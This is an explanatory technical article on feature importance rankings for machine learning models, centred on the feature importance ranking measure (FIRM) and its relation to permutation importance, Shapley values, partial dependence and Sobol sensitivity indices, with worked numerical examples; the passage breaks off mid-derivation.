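# Feature importance ranking measures and the problem of comparing importance across features

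## What a feature importance ranking is

A feature importance ranking orders the inputs of a trained predictor, or quantities computed from those inputs, by how much they matter to the predictor's output. For example, a hospital with a model that predicts disease from forty blood measurements might want to know which measurements affect the predictions most. An importance measure is a formula that gives each feature a number, and sorting the numbers produces the ranking. Researchers have proposed many measures, and two of them applied to the same model often rank its features differently.

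Ranking variables by importance is older than machine learning. Applied researchers have long asked statisticians which variables in a regression matter most. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, found that such rankings were especially common in ecology, management research and market research, where the analysis is usually called "key driver analysis". A 1989 literature survey by Kruskal and Majors, which Grömping cites, drew on articles from chemistry, banking, medicine, psychology, legal studies and history. Clinical researchers now ask the same question about machine learning models. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes "which variables matter most" as a common first question about any predictive model. Grömping concluded that none of the regression measures had a convincing theoretical basis, though some were useful for a crude assessment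 where good subject-matter theory was lacking.

### Predictors, scores and features

Most predictors use a scoring function s to turn an input x into a real number, then compare that number with a threshold if a yes-or-no answer is needed. In *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009) build on s because standard models for classification, regression and ranking all have one, whatever their internal design.

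A feature here is any real-valued function f of the input. It can be a single input variable, the product of two variables, or a step function that equals 1 when a variable exceeds some limit and 0 otherwise. For a DNA sequence, a feature might be the presence of a given substring at a given position. The predictor need not receive or compute the feature. For example, a model trained on height and weight has no input for body mass index. But body mass index is a function of height and weight, so one can still ask how the model's score varies with it.

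In a linear model the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each input has exactly one weight. A kernel machine works differently. It stores training examples z₁, …, zₙ and scores a new input by its similarity to them:

s(x) = α₁k(z₁, x) + … + αₙk(zₙ, x) + b

Here k is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The common Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The weights α belong to training examples. A kernel machine trained on 500 patients with 20 measurements each has up to 500 weights, one per patient and none per measurement. Zien and colleagues point out that one can convert the α's into feature weights for some kernels, but only when the trained machine uses a limited number of features.

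A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. An input variable such as age affects the score along many paths and through many weights, so the network has no single weight for age.

### Why a weight is not an importance

Linear models seem to escape the difficulty, since every input has a weight and one could simply sort the weights by size. A small invented example shows what goes wrong. A model predicts the harvest of a plot, in kilograms, from the season's rainfall in centimetres and the fertiliser applied in kilograms:

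s = 3 × rainfall + 2 × fertiliser

Rainfall ranks first when the features are sorted by weight. If the farmer records rainfall in millimetres instead of centimetres, every rainfall value becomes ten times larger, so the rainfall weight has to be divided by ten, to 0.3, to compensate. Fertiliser, with a weight of 2, then ranks first, even though the model makes the same predictions as before.

Zien and colleagues note that, in general, one can give a feature any apparent importance by rescaling the input and its weight in opposite directions. The problem also arises in ordinary practice. In Grömping's example of a regression that includes height, switching from centimetres to metres greatly increases the height coefficient.

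Achen, whose argument Grömping reviews, considered raw weights the right measure of theoretical importance when the variables have a natural scale. A weight correctly gives the change in score per unit of input, but comparing weights is a problem when the inputs have different units, such as centimetres of rain and kilograms of fertiliser. Standardised coefficients, which multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its input, remove the dependence on units but have also drawn objections.

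### Three questions put to one ranking

People read importance rankings as answers to three different questions: which features the model uses, which features are associated with the target (the quantity the model predicts), and which features would change the outcome if someone altered them in the real world.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate these questions by working out what zero importance would mean for each:

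- A model makes no use of a feature if changing that feature alone, with the other inputs fixed, never alters the score.
- A feature has no association with the target if the two are statistically independent.
- A feature has no causal effect if setting it to one value or another leaves the distribution of the target unchanged.

A feature has zero predictive value when the best model available without it predicts as well as the best model with it.

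A feature's association with the target can differ from the model's reliance on it. Suppose the features x₁ and x₂ are identical and the target equals them. The model s = x₂ predicts perfectly without using x₁, although x₁ is just as strongly associated with the target. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) describe the opposite case in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. Two identical features are both independent of the target, and the model is s = x₁ − x₂. On unshuffled data the two inputs cancel, so the score is always 0, and the mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ among the examples breaks the cancellation and raises the error to 3. By that test the model relies on x₁, even though x₁ carries no information about the target.

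Association is itself ambiguous. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor studying several biomarkers for a disease. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease at all, or whether one particular biomarker is worth measuring once the others are known. The two answers can be completely different. If a target is 1 exactly when two fair coin flips differ, either flip alone is useless for predicting it, but the two together determine it. Ewald and colleagues argue that no single importance score can give insight into more than one type of association at a time.

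Importance rankings are even less able to show whether a feature causes the outcome. Suppose fertiliser raises the harvest only by raising soil nitrogen. Once the nitrogen level is known, fertiliser records add nothing to the prediction, so a measure of added predictive value would give fertiliser zero, although spreading more of it would increase the harvest. Conversely, a barometer reading predicts rain without causing it. Raskutti and colleagues prove that zero association and zero causal effect coincide when the feature's values are assigned at random, as in an experiment, but most training data is observational. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) reports that analysts routinely take importance for a prediction as evidence of causation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, add that most methods for crediting individual predictions to features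 become causal only under assumptions that users rarely state and that rarely hold.

Measuring how much a model uses a feature requires deciding which model is meant. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for computing importance, distinguishes a feature's importance to one fitted model, to the learning algorithm that would fit a slightly different model to each new sample, and to the true relationship in the population. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer "model reliance" to "importance" for a prediction model's dependence on a variable, partly because another analyst's model may predict almost equally well while relying on entirely different variables.

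### Global and local importance, scores and orders

Global importance describes a feature's role over the whole distribution of inputs, and local importance describes its role in one prediction. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, show how much the result depends on the definition of importance, even for a linear image classifier. The score's sensitivity to a pixel is the square of the pixel's weight, which is the same for every image. The pixel's contribution to the score of one image is its weight times its brightness, which is zero where the pixel is dark. In a photograph of a scooter, an empty stretch of street can have high sensitivity, because painting a wheel there would raise the score, but contribute little to the photograph's actual score.

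Analysts often build a global score by averaging the absolute values of local scores over many inputs. A feature that determines the output in a few rare cases but has no effect elsewhere can rank low on this average.

Importance scores also contain more information than the ranking they produce. Scores of 72 and 18 give the same order as scores of 19 and 18, though the second pair is nearly tied. But a ranking can stay the same when every score changes. For example, the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) of Zien and colleagues measures how much the average output of the model's scoring function s varies with a feature's value. Doubling s doubles every feature's FIRM score but leaves the ranking within that model unchanged.

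Users tend to read the order more closely than the values. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give the example of a scientist who predicts disease risk from genetic profiles and then selects the highest-scoring genes for further study. That choice depends on which genes make the list. Explanations written for users tend to name only a few features, to avoid overwhelming the reader, and the scores often come in units that few people have a feel for, such as squared error. However, a ranking has a top even when no feature matters much, and if its scores are unsigned, it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk.

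### Four common tools

The harvest model can serve as an example for all four. Across the plots, rainfall averages 10 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and fertiliser averages 5 kg with a standard deviation of 3 kg. The two are independent, and the model's errors are uncorrelated with both.

**Permutation importance** is the rise in a model's error when one feature's values are shuffled among the examples, with no retraining. Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Burk and colleagues write it as

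E[L(Y, s(X̃))] − E[L(Y, s(X))]

where Y is the target, L is the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) and X̃ is the input X with the one feature shuffled. With squared error, the harvest model's loss rises by twice the squared weight times the feature's variance, which comes to 18 for rainfall and 72 for fertiliser. Fertiliser leads because it varies more from plot to plot, and recording rainfall in millimetres changes neither number. Fisher and colleagues divide the two losses instead of subtracting them, so that a value of 2 means the loss doubles and a value of 1 means no reliance.

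**Shapley values** come from the theory of cooperative games. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all subsets S of the other features:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features and v(S) is the value of having only the features in S. The factorials weight the subsets as if the features arrived one at a time in random order. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP, which applies the idea to single predictions by taking v(S) to be the expected prediction given the features in S. The contributions then add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. For a linear model with independent inputs, each contribution is the weight times the input's value minus its mean. For example, the model predicts 48 for a plot with 12 cm of rain and 6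 kg of fertiliser, which is 8 above the average of 40. Rainfall contributes 6 of that difference and fertiliser 2, so rainfall ranks first for this plot, although fertiliser ranks first over all plots.

**Partial dependence** is the average of s when one input is set to a value t and the others keep their own joint distribution. Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001) estimates it by setting the input to t in every training example and averaging the resulting scores. This gives the curves 3t + 10 for rainfall and 2t + 30 for fertiliser. The standard deviation of each curve over the plots can serve as an importance score, which is 3 for rainfall and 6 for fertiliser. Friedman contrasted partial dependence with the average of s over cases that actually have the value t, which also reflects the values that other inputs tend to take in those cases. FIRM starts from this second average.

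**Deletion and insertion curves** test a ranking produced by another method. They plot the model's output as features are removed or added in ranked order. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined both curves for images in *RISE*. With a good ranking, the output should fall quickly under deletion, giving a small area under the curve, and rise quickly under insertion, giving a large area. Removing a feature means replacing its value. They replaced deleted pixels with a constant value and started insertion from a blurred picture. In the harvest example, replacing the same plot's inputs with their averages one at a time takes the score from 48 to 42 to 40 if rainfall is replaced first, and from 48 to 46 to 40 if fertiliser is. Deletion therefore favours ranking rainfall first, as SHAP did for this plot, though how much such a test proves is open to dispute.

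The same disagreements appear with real data. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features, using 731 observations, and it explained about 90% of the variance on test data. They then ranked the features by permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values without retraining the model, and by leave-one-covariate-out importance, which retrains the model without the feature and measures how much the error grows. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records ranked in the top six under both measures, but in different orders. Only retraining lets the model use the remaining features to replace the missing one.

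Local methods disagree at least as much. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 (1 would mean identical orders) between two explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they chose among methods. Ewald and colleagues report that the practitioners relied mostly on superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched what they already believed.

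## The feature importance ranking measure: definition and properties

Zien and colleagues designed the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) to work for any predictor and any feature. Its definition has two steps.

### The definition

Let X be an input drawn at random from the input distribution. The first step is to find the conditional expected score of a feature f at the value t:

q_f(t) = E[s(X) | f(X) = t]

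The second step is to measure how much this average moves as the feature varies. FIRM is the standard deviation of the conditional expected score over the feature's own distribution:

Q_f = √Var[q_f(f(X))]

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 100. Half of the applicants missed no payments last year and score 60 on average, 30% missed one payment and average 50, and 20% missed two and average 40. The overall average is 53. The FIRM of the number of missed payments is the standard deviation of the three group averages, weighted by group size, which is 7.8. If all three groups averaged 53, FIRM would be 0. Score differences within a group do not affect FIRM, and small groups get little weight.

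Unlike partial dependence, FIRM accounts for correlation between the inputs. In the harvest example, where the score is 3 × rainfall + 2 × fertiliser, the inputs are independent, so FIRM matches the partial dependence scores of 3 and 6. Suppose instead that farmers on wetter plots also spread more fertiliser, with a linear relationship and a correlation of 0.5. A plot with one more centimetre of rain then has 1.5 kg more fertiliser on average, so its average score is 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 6 higher. FIRM rises to 6 for rainfall and, by the same reasoning, to 7.5 for fertiliser, while the partial dependence scores stay at 3 and 6.

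The name FIRM also refers to the partial dependence version. In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018) proposed scoring a feature by how far its partial dependence curve departs from a flat line. They use the curve's standard deviation for a numerical feature and a quarter of the curve's range for a categorical one. The documentation of *vi_firm*, a function in the R package vip, describes this method as "a simple feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) approach". Running it on the correlated harvest data would give roughly 3 and 6, not 6 and 7.5.

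### Three aims

Zien and colleagues required the measure to be "universal", meaning that it applies to any learning machine and any feature. It also had to be "objective", so that rescaling a feature cannot change its importance and the measure does not pick arbitrarily among correlated features. Finally, it had to be "intelligent", meaning that it exploits the connections between related features.

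FIRM meets the first aim almost by construction, because its definition uses only s, f and the distribution of X. It can even be computed without a predictor, by using the training labels in place of the scores.

Any function of the input counts as a feature in FIRM, so a ranking depends on which features the analyst includes. No feature can have a FIRM above the standard deviation of the score s. The score is itself a function of the input, and it always reaches that limit. The definition also requires the input distribution, which analysts rarely know, so in practice they have to approximate FIRM.

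### Binary features

Many useful features have only two values, such as whether a patient smokes. Let f equal a with probability p_a and b with probability p_b = 1 − p_a, and write q_a and q_b for the average scores in the two groups. The overall average is p_a q_a + p_b q_b. The average of group a therefore differs from it by p_b(q_a − q_b), and that of group b by −p_a(q_a − q_b). Squaring these differences and weighting them by group size gives the variance:

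p_a p_b²(q_a − q_b)² + p_b p_a²(q_a − q_b)² = p_a p_b(q_a − q_b)²

The last step uses p_a + p_b = 1. Zien and colleagues take the square root but keep the sign of the difference, so that the result also shows the direction of the effect:

Q_f = (q_a − q_b)√(p_a p_b)

The values a and b do not appear on the right-hand side, so smoking can be coded as 0 and 1 or as −1 and 1 without changing the result. Multiplying the slope of the line through the two group averages by the feature's standard deviation gives the same number.

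Zien and colleagues tested FIRM on the logical formula "x₁, or neither x₁ nor x₂", which is false only when x₁ is false and x₂ is true. They trained a support vector machine, a common type of kernel machine, on all eight combinations of x₁, x₂ and an irrelevant third variable. The largest weight in the trained machine was on x₂. FIRM ranked the combination "x₁ and not x₂" highest, which Zien and colleagues judged closer to the truth.

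Zien and colleagues also computed FIRM from the true labels, coded as 1 for true and 0 for false. The average label is 0 where the feature "not x₁, and x₂" holds and 1 elsewhere. The feature holds in a quarter of the cases, so its FIRM is (0 − 1)√(1/4 × 3/4) = −0.43. The variable x₁ gets 0.25 and the irrelevant variable gets 0. This ranking did not match the FIRM ranking from the machine, because the machine had not learned the formula perfectly. They regarded the mismatch as correct, since they designed the measure to describe the learner and not the problem.

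For a linear model whose inputs are independent and equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability, the FIRM of each input is its weight. The feature that is 1 when x₁ and x₂ both equal 1, and 0 otherwise, has a FIRM of (w₁ + w₂)/√3. If both weights are 1, this is about 1.15, so the combined feature ranks above either input even though the model only adds the two inputs.

### Linear models with Gaussian inputs

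FIRM also has an exact formula for a linear score when the inputs have a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, whose entry Σ_jk is the covariance of x_j and x_k, and let every input have mean zero. When x_j equals t, the average value of x_k is tΣ_jk/Σ_jj. Substituting these averages into the score gives a straight line:

q_j(t) = b + (t/Σ_jj)(w₁Σ_j1 + w₂Σ_j2 + … + w_dΣ_jd)

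The standard deviation of x_j is √Σ_jj, and multiplying the slope by it gives

Q_j = (w₁Σ_j1 + w₂Σ_j2 + … + w_dΣ_jd)/√Σ_jj

For all inputs together, this is Q = D⁻¹Σw, where D is the diagonal matrix of the standard deviations. The sum in brackets is the covariance between x_j and the score, so in this setting FIRM equals their correlation times the standard deviation of the score. It ranks inputs by how strongly they correlate with the score, whatever their own weights.

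Zien and colleagues used near-duplicate inputs to show that two models can make almost the same predictions even though their weights lead to very different feature rankings. Lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of the weights, tends to keep one of two near-duplicates more or less at random and give the other a weight of zero. A penalty on squared weights tends to divide the weight about equally between them.

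Suppose that x₁ and x₂ both have variance 1 and that their correlation is 0.9. Then Q₁ = w₁ + 0.9w₂ and Q₂ = 0.9w₁ + w₂. The table compares these values with a measure based on gradients, which Zien and colleagues quote from Friedman:

I_j = √( E[(∂s/∂x_j)²] × Var[X_j] )

The derivative ∂s/∂x_j is the rate at which the score changes when x_j changes and the other inputs stay fixed. For a linear model, I_j is the absolute value of the weight on x_j times the standard deviation of x_j, regardless of how the inputs are correlated.

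| Weights of x₁ and x₂ | FIRM of x₁ and x₂ | Gradient-based measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.9 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 1 and 1 |

In the first two rows, FIRM hardly depends on which training method produced the model, so it largely achieves the aim of not choosing arbitrarily among correlated features. The order can still be arbitrary, because if lasso had kept x₂ instead of x₁, the scores would be 0.9 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. But these scores differ by only 0.1, whereas the weights would differ by 1.

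The third row shows the drawback. Raising x₁ by one unit, with x₂ fixed, raises the score by one unit. But x₁ and x₂ usually rise together and their effects nearly cancel, so FIRM is only 0.1. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, compare this mixing of effects to omitted variable bias in regression, where a coefficient absorbs the effects of omitted variables. They also require that an input absent from the model have zero importance. The 0.9 in the first row violates this requirement. Whether a measure should assign importance to an unused input depends on what the ranking is for.

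The third aim, using the connections between features, makes FIRM depend on both the model and the population. Suppose two hospitals use the same model, which uses only one of two measurements. If the correlation between the measurements is 0.9 among the first hospital's patients and 0 among the second's, the FIRM of the unused measurement is 0.9 at the first hospital and 0 at the second.

Zien and colleagues show that for ordinary linear regression with unlimited training data, the weights drop out of the formula, and FIRM depends only on the covariance of each standardised input with the target. It therefore gives the same ranking as sorting the inputs by their correlation with the target, which needs no model. However, because FIRM uses correlations, it can also identify features that the model never received. Zien and colleagues had already used this idea for DNA substrings in positional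 oligomer importance matrices (POIMs), which FIRM generalises.

### Invariance to transformations of the feature

Zien and colleagues proved that rescaling a feature leaves FIRM unchanged in several special cases, including all binary features, and took this as a sign that FIRM behaves well in general. The definition in fact guarantees much more. Let g be any one-to-one function, meaning that different values of f always give different values of g(f), and let h = g(f) be the transformed feature. The inputs with h(X) = g(t) are exactly the inputs with f(X) = t, so the average score over them is the same:

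q_h(g(t)) = q_f(t)

Each input therefore has the same conditional expected score under either feature, and the standard deviation over all inputs is the same too. The signed versions of the formulas may change sign, but not size. So FIRM stays the same whether rainfall is measured in centimetres or millimetres, whether income is recorded in dollars or as a logarithm, and however postcodes are renumbered.

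Changing a feature's units does not affect the gradient-based measure, but taking its logarithm can. Suppose the score is the natural logarithm of income and has a standard normal distribution. Both measures equal 1 when the feature is log income. When the feature is income itself, FIRM is still 1, but the gradient-based measure is 5.9 because the logarithm is very steep at low incomes.

A transformation that merges values of a feature can lower FIRM but cannot raise it. For example, if s = x and x is normal with standard deviation 1, replacing x with a feature that records only whether x is positive lowers FIRM from 1 to about 0.8.

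FIRM has no such protection against changes to the score. Zien and colleagues recommend dividing Q_f by the standard deviation of s before comparing different models, which removes the effect of rescaling s. But a nonlinear change to the score can still reorder the features within a single model. For example, a classifier's score, in log-odds, might be x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and x₂ is independently 10 in 4% of cases and 0 otherwise. FIRM is then 1 for x₁ and 1.96 for x₂. After converting the score to a probability, FIRM is 0.22 for x₁ and 0.10 for x₂. The conversion reverses the ranking of the features even though it keeps the cases in the same order.

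### The first-order Sobol index

Engineers and environmental scientists have a closely related measure. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how the output of a model, often a computer simulation, depends on its inputs. Its variance-based branch uses Sobol indices. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, define the first-order index of an input as the variance of the conditional expected output divided by the total variance. In the notation used here, that is

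S_j = Var(E[s(X) | x_j]) / Var(s(X))

The first-order Sobol index is S_j = Q_j²/Var(s), where Q_j is the FIRM of feature j. Its square root is the standardised FIRM that Zien and colleagues recommend for comparing models.

The identity follows from the two definitions. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) write FIRM as the square root of this numerator in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The worked examples also agree. Iooss and Prieur consider a model that uses only x₁, with a second input whose correlation with x₁ is ρ, and find first-order indices of 1 and ρ². For ρ = 0.9, the second index is 0.81, which is the square of the 0.9 in the near-duplicate table.

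The Sobol literature is older, but Zien and colleagues do not mention it. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Position Paper* that such gaps are common. They trace variance-based sensitivity analysis to Hoeffding's 1948 work and say that machine learning developed largely independently of sensitivity analysis and did not fully credit related work from that field.

The variance of the score is the sum of Q_f², the square of FIRM, and the average variance that remains once f is known. Q_f² is therefore the average reduction in the score's variance from learning the feature's value. With independent inputs, the first-order indices add up to at most 1, and any shortfall is the share of variance due to interactions. With correlated inputs, the sum can exceed 1 because the same variance is counted for more than one input. It is 1.81 in Iooss and Prieur's example.

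### Pure interactions

The link to Sobol indices also exposes a serious weakness, since a first-order index leaves out everything that an input does only in combination with others. Consider the model

s = x₁x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. When x₁ equals 1, the score is x₂, which averages 0. When x₁ equals −1, the score is −x₂, which also averages 0. The conditional expected score is flat, so Q is 0 for x₁, and by symmetry it is 0 for x₂. But changing either input always reverses the sign of the score. The product x₁x₂, taken as a feature, has a FIRM of 1, the highest value possible for this model.

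Other measures give very different results for the same model:

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| FIRM | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of partial dependence | 0 | 0 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley split of the variance | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For permutation importance, suppose the target is exactly x₁x₂, so the model starts with no error. After shuffling x₁, the prediction is still right half the time. The other half of the time, it has the wrong sign and is off by 2, for a squared error of 4, so the average squared error is 2.

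The Shapley split assigns to each set of inputs the share of the variance explained by knowing them. The two inputs explain all of the variance together but none of it alone, so the input added second gets the whole share of 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each input one half. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) reports the same pattern for an interaction between independent Gaussian inputs, where each input has a first-order index of zero and receives half of the interaction variance.

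An exact zero requires exact cancellation, which is unusual in real data. If x₂ equals 1 in 60% of cases instead of 50%, its average is 0.2 and the FIRM of x₁ rises to 0.2, which is still small for an input that can reverse every prediction. A low FIRM is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a feature.

### Total-effect indices

Sensitivity analysts usually respond to this problem with a second index. The total-effect index of x_j is the average variance that remains in the score when every input except x_j is fixed, as a share of the total:

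T_j = E[Var(s(X) | all inputs except x_j)] / Var(s(X))

In the product example, the score can still be −1 or 1 when x₂ is fixed, so T₁ = 1, and likewise T₂ = 1. *Look at the Variance!* (2021) applies Sobol indices to black-box models and uses the gap between an input's total and first-order indices as a sign of interaction. An input whose total index is far above its first-order index interacts strongly with others.

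Permutation importance is closely related to T_j. When the inputs are independent and the model predicts the target perfectly, permutation importance under squared error is twice the numerator of T_j, which explains the value of 2 above.

The total index also has limitations. It counts an interaction once for every input involved, so the two indices in the product example add up to 2, and it doesn't identify which other input is involved in the interaction. It also shrinks when inputs are correlated, because fixing the other inputs nearly fixes x_j as well. For a linear model with two inputs of variance 1 and correlation ρ, Iooss and Prieur find that the numerator of the index is w_j²(1 − ρ²). If two near-duplicates have weights of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, each total index is only 0.05, although the two inputs together determine the whole score.

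Zhu and Apley warn that such shrinkage can cause a minor independent input to rank first. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ each have a weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and that an independent input x₃ with variance 1 has a weight of 0.2. The numerators are then 0.02 each for x₁ and x₂, and 0.04 for x₃.

FIRM and the total index can give opposite rankings when the inputs are correlated and the model contains an interaction. Iooss and Prieur analyse the model s = x₁ + x₂x₃ with Gaussian inputs, where x₁ and x₃ are correlated and x₂ is independent of both. The values in the table come from their formulas, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9.

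| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRM | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| First-order index | 0.500 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Total index | 0.095 | 0.500 | 0.095 |
| Shapley share of the variance | 0.365 | 0.318 | 0.318 |

x₂ ranks first by the total index and last by FIRM. The inputs x₂ and x₃ have the same role in the product, but x₃ has a FIRM of 0.9 only because it correlates with x₁. The total index of x₁ is also below its first-order index, so the difference between the two no longer measures interaction. The Shapley shares are more balanced and add up to 1, but they do not separate an input's own effect from its interactions and correlations.

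According to Iooss and Prieur, estimating Sobol indices by random sampling takes hundreds or thousands of model evaluations for each input, and Shapley shares require a further loop. They used about 730,000 evaluations for a test function with three inputs. For slow simulations, they replaced the model with a fast statistical approximation, and one fitted to 200 runs of the same function gave satisfactory estimates. Evaluating a trained predictor usually takes little computation, so the harder task is drawing realistic values of x_j with all the other inputs fixed.

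Two recent proposals avoid this task. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) estimates total indices from data by comparing nearest neighbours, without fitting any model, so its result describes the data rather than a particular predictor. Zhu and Apley add up the effects of many small changes in x_j, each made close to real data points. Their measure includes interactions, does not shrink when inputs are correlated, and is zero for any input that the model doesn't use. It therefore does not meet the third aim of Zien and colleagues.

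Partial dependence has a simpler fix. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) measures how much the score varies with an input for each example, then averages these amounts. In the product example, the score rises with x₁ when x₂ is 1 and falls when x₂ is −1. These two effects cancel when the curves are averaged first, but not when the amounts of variation are averaged. The method needs the same number of model evaluations as partial dependence.

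### Pair features

FIRM handles interactions by adding combinations of inputs to the list of features. The product feature in s = x₁x₂ has a FIRM of 1, so it would come first in a ranking that includes products.

This works only if the analyst guesses the right form of combination. The analyst can avoid guessing by treating the pair of values as a single feature. If each input is −1 or 1, for instance, the analyst could number the four combinations from 1 to 4, since FIRM is invariant to the numbering. The square of this feature's FIRM, as a share of the variance, is the closed Sobol index of the pair. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) defines closed indices for groups of any size. A closed index includes the effects of the group's inputs and their interactions with each other, but not their interactions with inputs outside the group.

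A pair of inputs can score high without interacting, as in the linear model above, where the pair reached 1.15. When inputs are independent, subtracting the two first-order indices from the pair's closed index isolates the interaction, but this fails when they are correlated. For the model that uses only x₁, with a near-duplicate x₂ at correlation 0.9, the subtraction gives 1 − 1 − 0.81 = −0.81, and a share of variance cannot be negative.

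The number of combinations also grows quickly. A model with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Checking pairs is not always enough, because for s = x₁x₂x₃ with independent inputs of −1 or 1, every single input and every pair has a FIRM of 0. Each conditional expected score for a combination is also estimated from fewer examples. Two inputs with ten values each produce 100 groups, so a dataset of 1,000 examples has an average of ten per group.

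## Estimating the measure from data

FIRM requires the average of the score s at each value the feature can take. Analysts rarely know the input distribution, and even when they do, the average of a nonlinear score rarely has a formula. Zien and colleagues therefore call the exact computation infeasible in general. They suggest either assuming a convenient input distribution or replacing the conditional expected score with a straight line. The Measure of Feature Importance (MFI), a later generalisation of FIRM, uses random sampling.

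### Averaging within groups

The most direct estimate follows the definition. The analyst runs the model on n examples, groups them by the value of the feature, and averages the scores in each group. If group t has n_t examples with an average score of m_t, and the overall average is m, the estimate is

Q_f ≈ √[ Σ (n_t/n)(m_t − m)² ]

where the sum runs over the groups. The formula uses the model's scores but not the true targets, so unlabelled examples are enough.

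Suppose a model scores eight patients for disease risk. The score is 10, plus 4 if the patient smokes, plus 2 for each daily drink.

| Patient | Smokes | Drinks per day | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | yes | 3 | 20 |
| 3 | yes | 3 | 20 |
| 4 | yes | 4 | 22 |
| 5 | no | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | no | 1 | 12 |
| 7 | no | 1 | 12 |
| 8 | no | 2 | 14 |

The smokers' scores average 20, the non-smokers' average 12, and the overall average is 16. Each group average is 4 away from 16, so the estimated FIRM of smoking is 4. The formula for binary features also gives (20 − 12) × √(½ × ½) = 4.

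Grouping by exact value fails for a continuous feature. If no two patients have the same blood pressure, every group contains one patient, and the group average is that patient's score. The estimate then equals the standard deviation of the scores, which is the highest value FIRM can take. Every feature without repeated values, including a column of random numbers, would tie as the most important.

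The usual remedy is to divide the feature's range into bins and average the scores within each bin. Wide bins average out real variation, while narrow bins contain few examples, so chance differences between their averages inflate the estimate. A few bins are enough when the score changes smoothly with the feature. If the score rises in a straight line with a uniformly distributed feature, four equal bins recover 97% of the true FIRM and ten recover 99.5%.

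### Fitting a line

When data are scarce, or when the score is known to depend linearly on the feature, Zien and colleagues recommend fitting a least-squares line to the scores. The slope of the line times the feature's standard deviation replaces the standard deviation of the group averages:

Q_f ≈ |slope| × SD(f)

This estimate requires fitting only one slope, however many values the feature has. For a binary feature it is exact, because a line can pass through both group averages. In the patient data, the line for smoking has a slope of 8 and the feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, so their product is again 4. For drinks per day, the line gives 4.08 and grouping by the exact number of drinks gives 4.12.

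Zien and colleagues tried the method on simulated data with two classes and three inputs, the third of which was pure noise. They trained a linear support vector machine and fitted a line to its scores for each input. The line was steepest for the second input, which carried most of the information about the class, and nearly flat for the noise.

A line cannot detect a U-shaped effect, however. Suppose a risk score is the squared distance of body temperature from 37 °C, and equal numbers of patients have temperatures of 35, 37 and 39 °C, giving scores of 4, 0 and 4. The fitted line is flat, so the slope estimate is 0, although temperature determines the score completely and has a FIRM of 1.9. Fitting a curve instead of a line can capture this effect but requires more data.

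The slope estimate can also change when the feature is transformed, while FIRM stays the same. In the earlier example where the score is log income, the estimate is 1 for log income but 0.76 for income itself.

### A Taylor approximation for Gaussian inputs

If the inputs have a joint normal distribution, Zien and colleagues can approximate FIRM from the model's formula and the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs. The derivation assumes that every input has mean zero, and it uses two approximations:

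1. Instead of averaging the scores of all inputs with x_j = t, the method scores only their average, whose k-th value is tΣ_jk/Σ_jj.
2. The result is a curve in t, which the method replaces with its tangent at t = 0.

Multiplying the slope of the tangent by the standard deviation of x_j gives

Q_j ≈ |Σ_j1 g₁ + Σ_j2 g₂ + … + Σ_jd g_d| / √Σ_jj

where g_k is the derivative of s with respect to x_k at the mean input. This is the exact formula for a linear model, with the derivatives in place of the weights.

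A kernel machine has no weights for its inputs, but it does have derivatives. For the Gaussian kernel k(z, x) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/γ²), where γ sets the width, the vector of derivatives at the mean is

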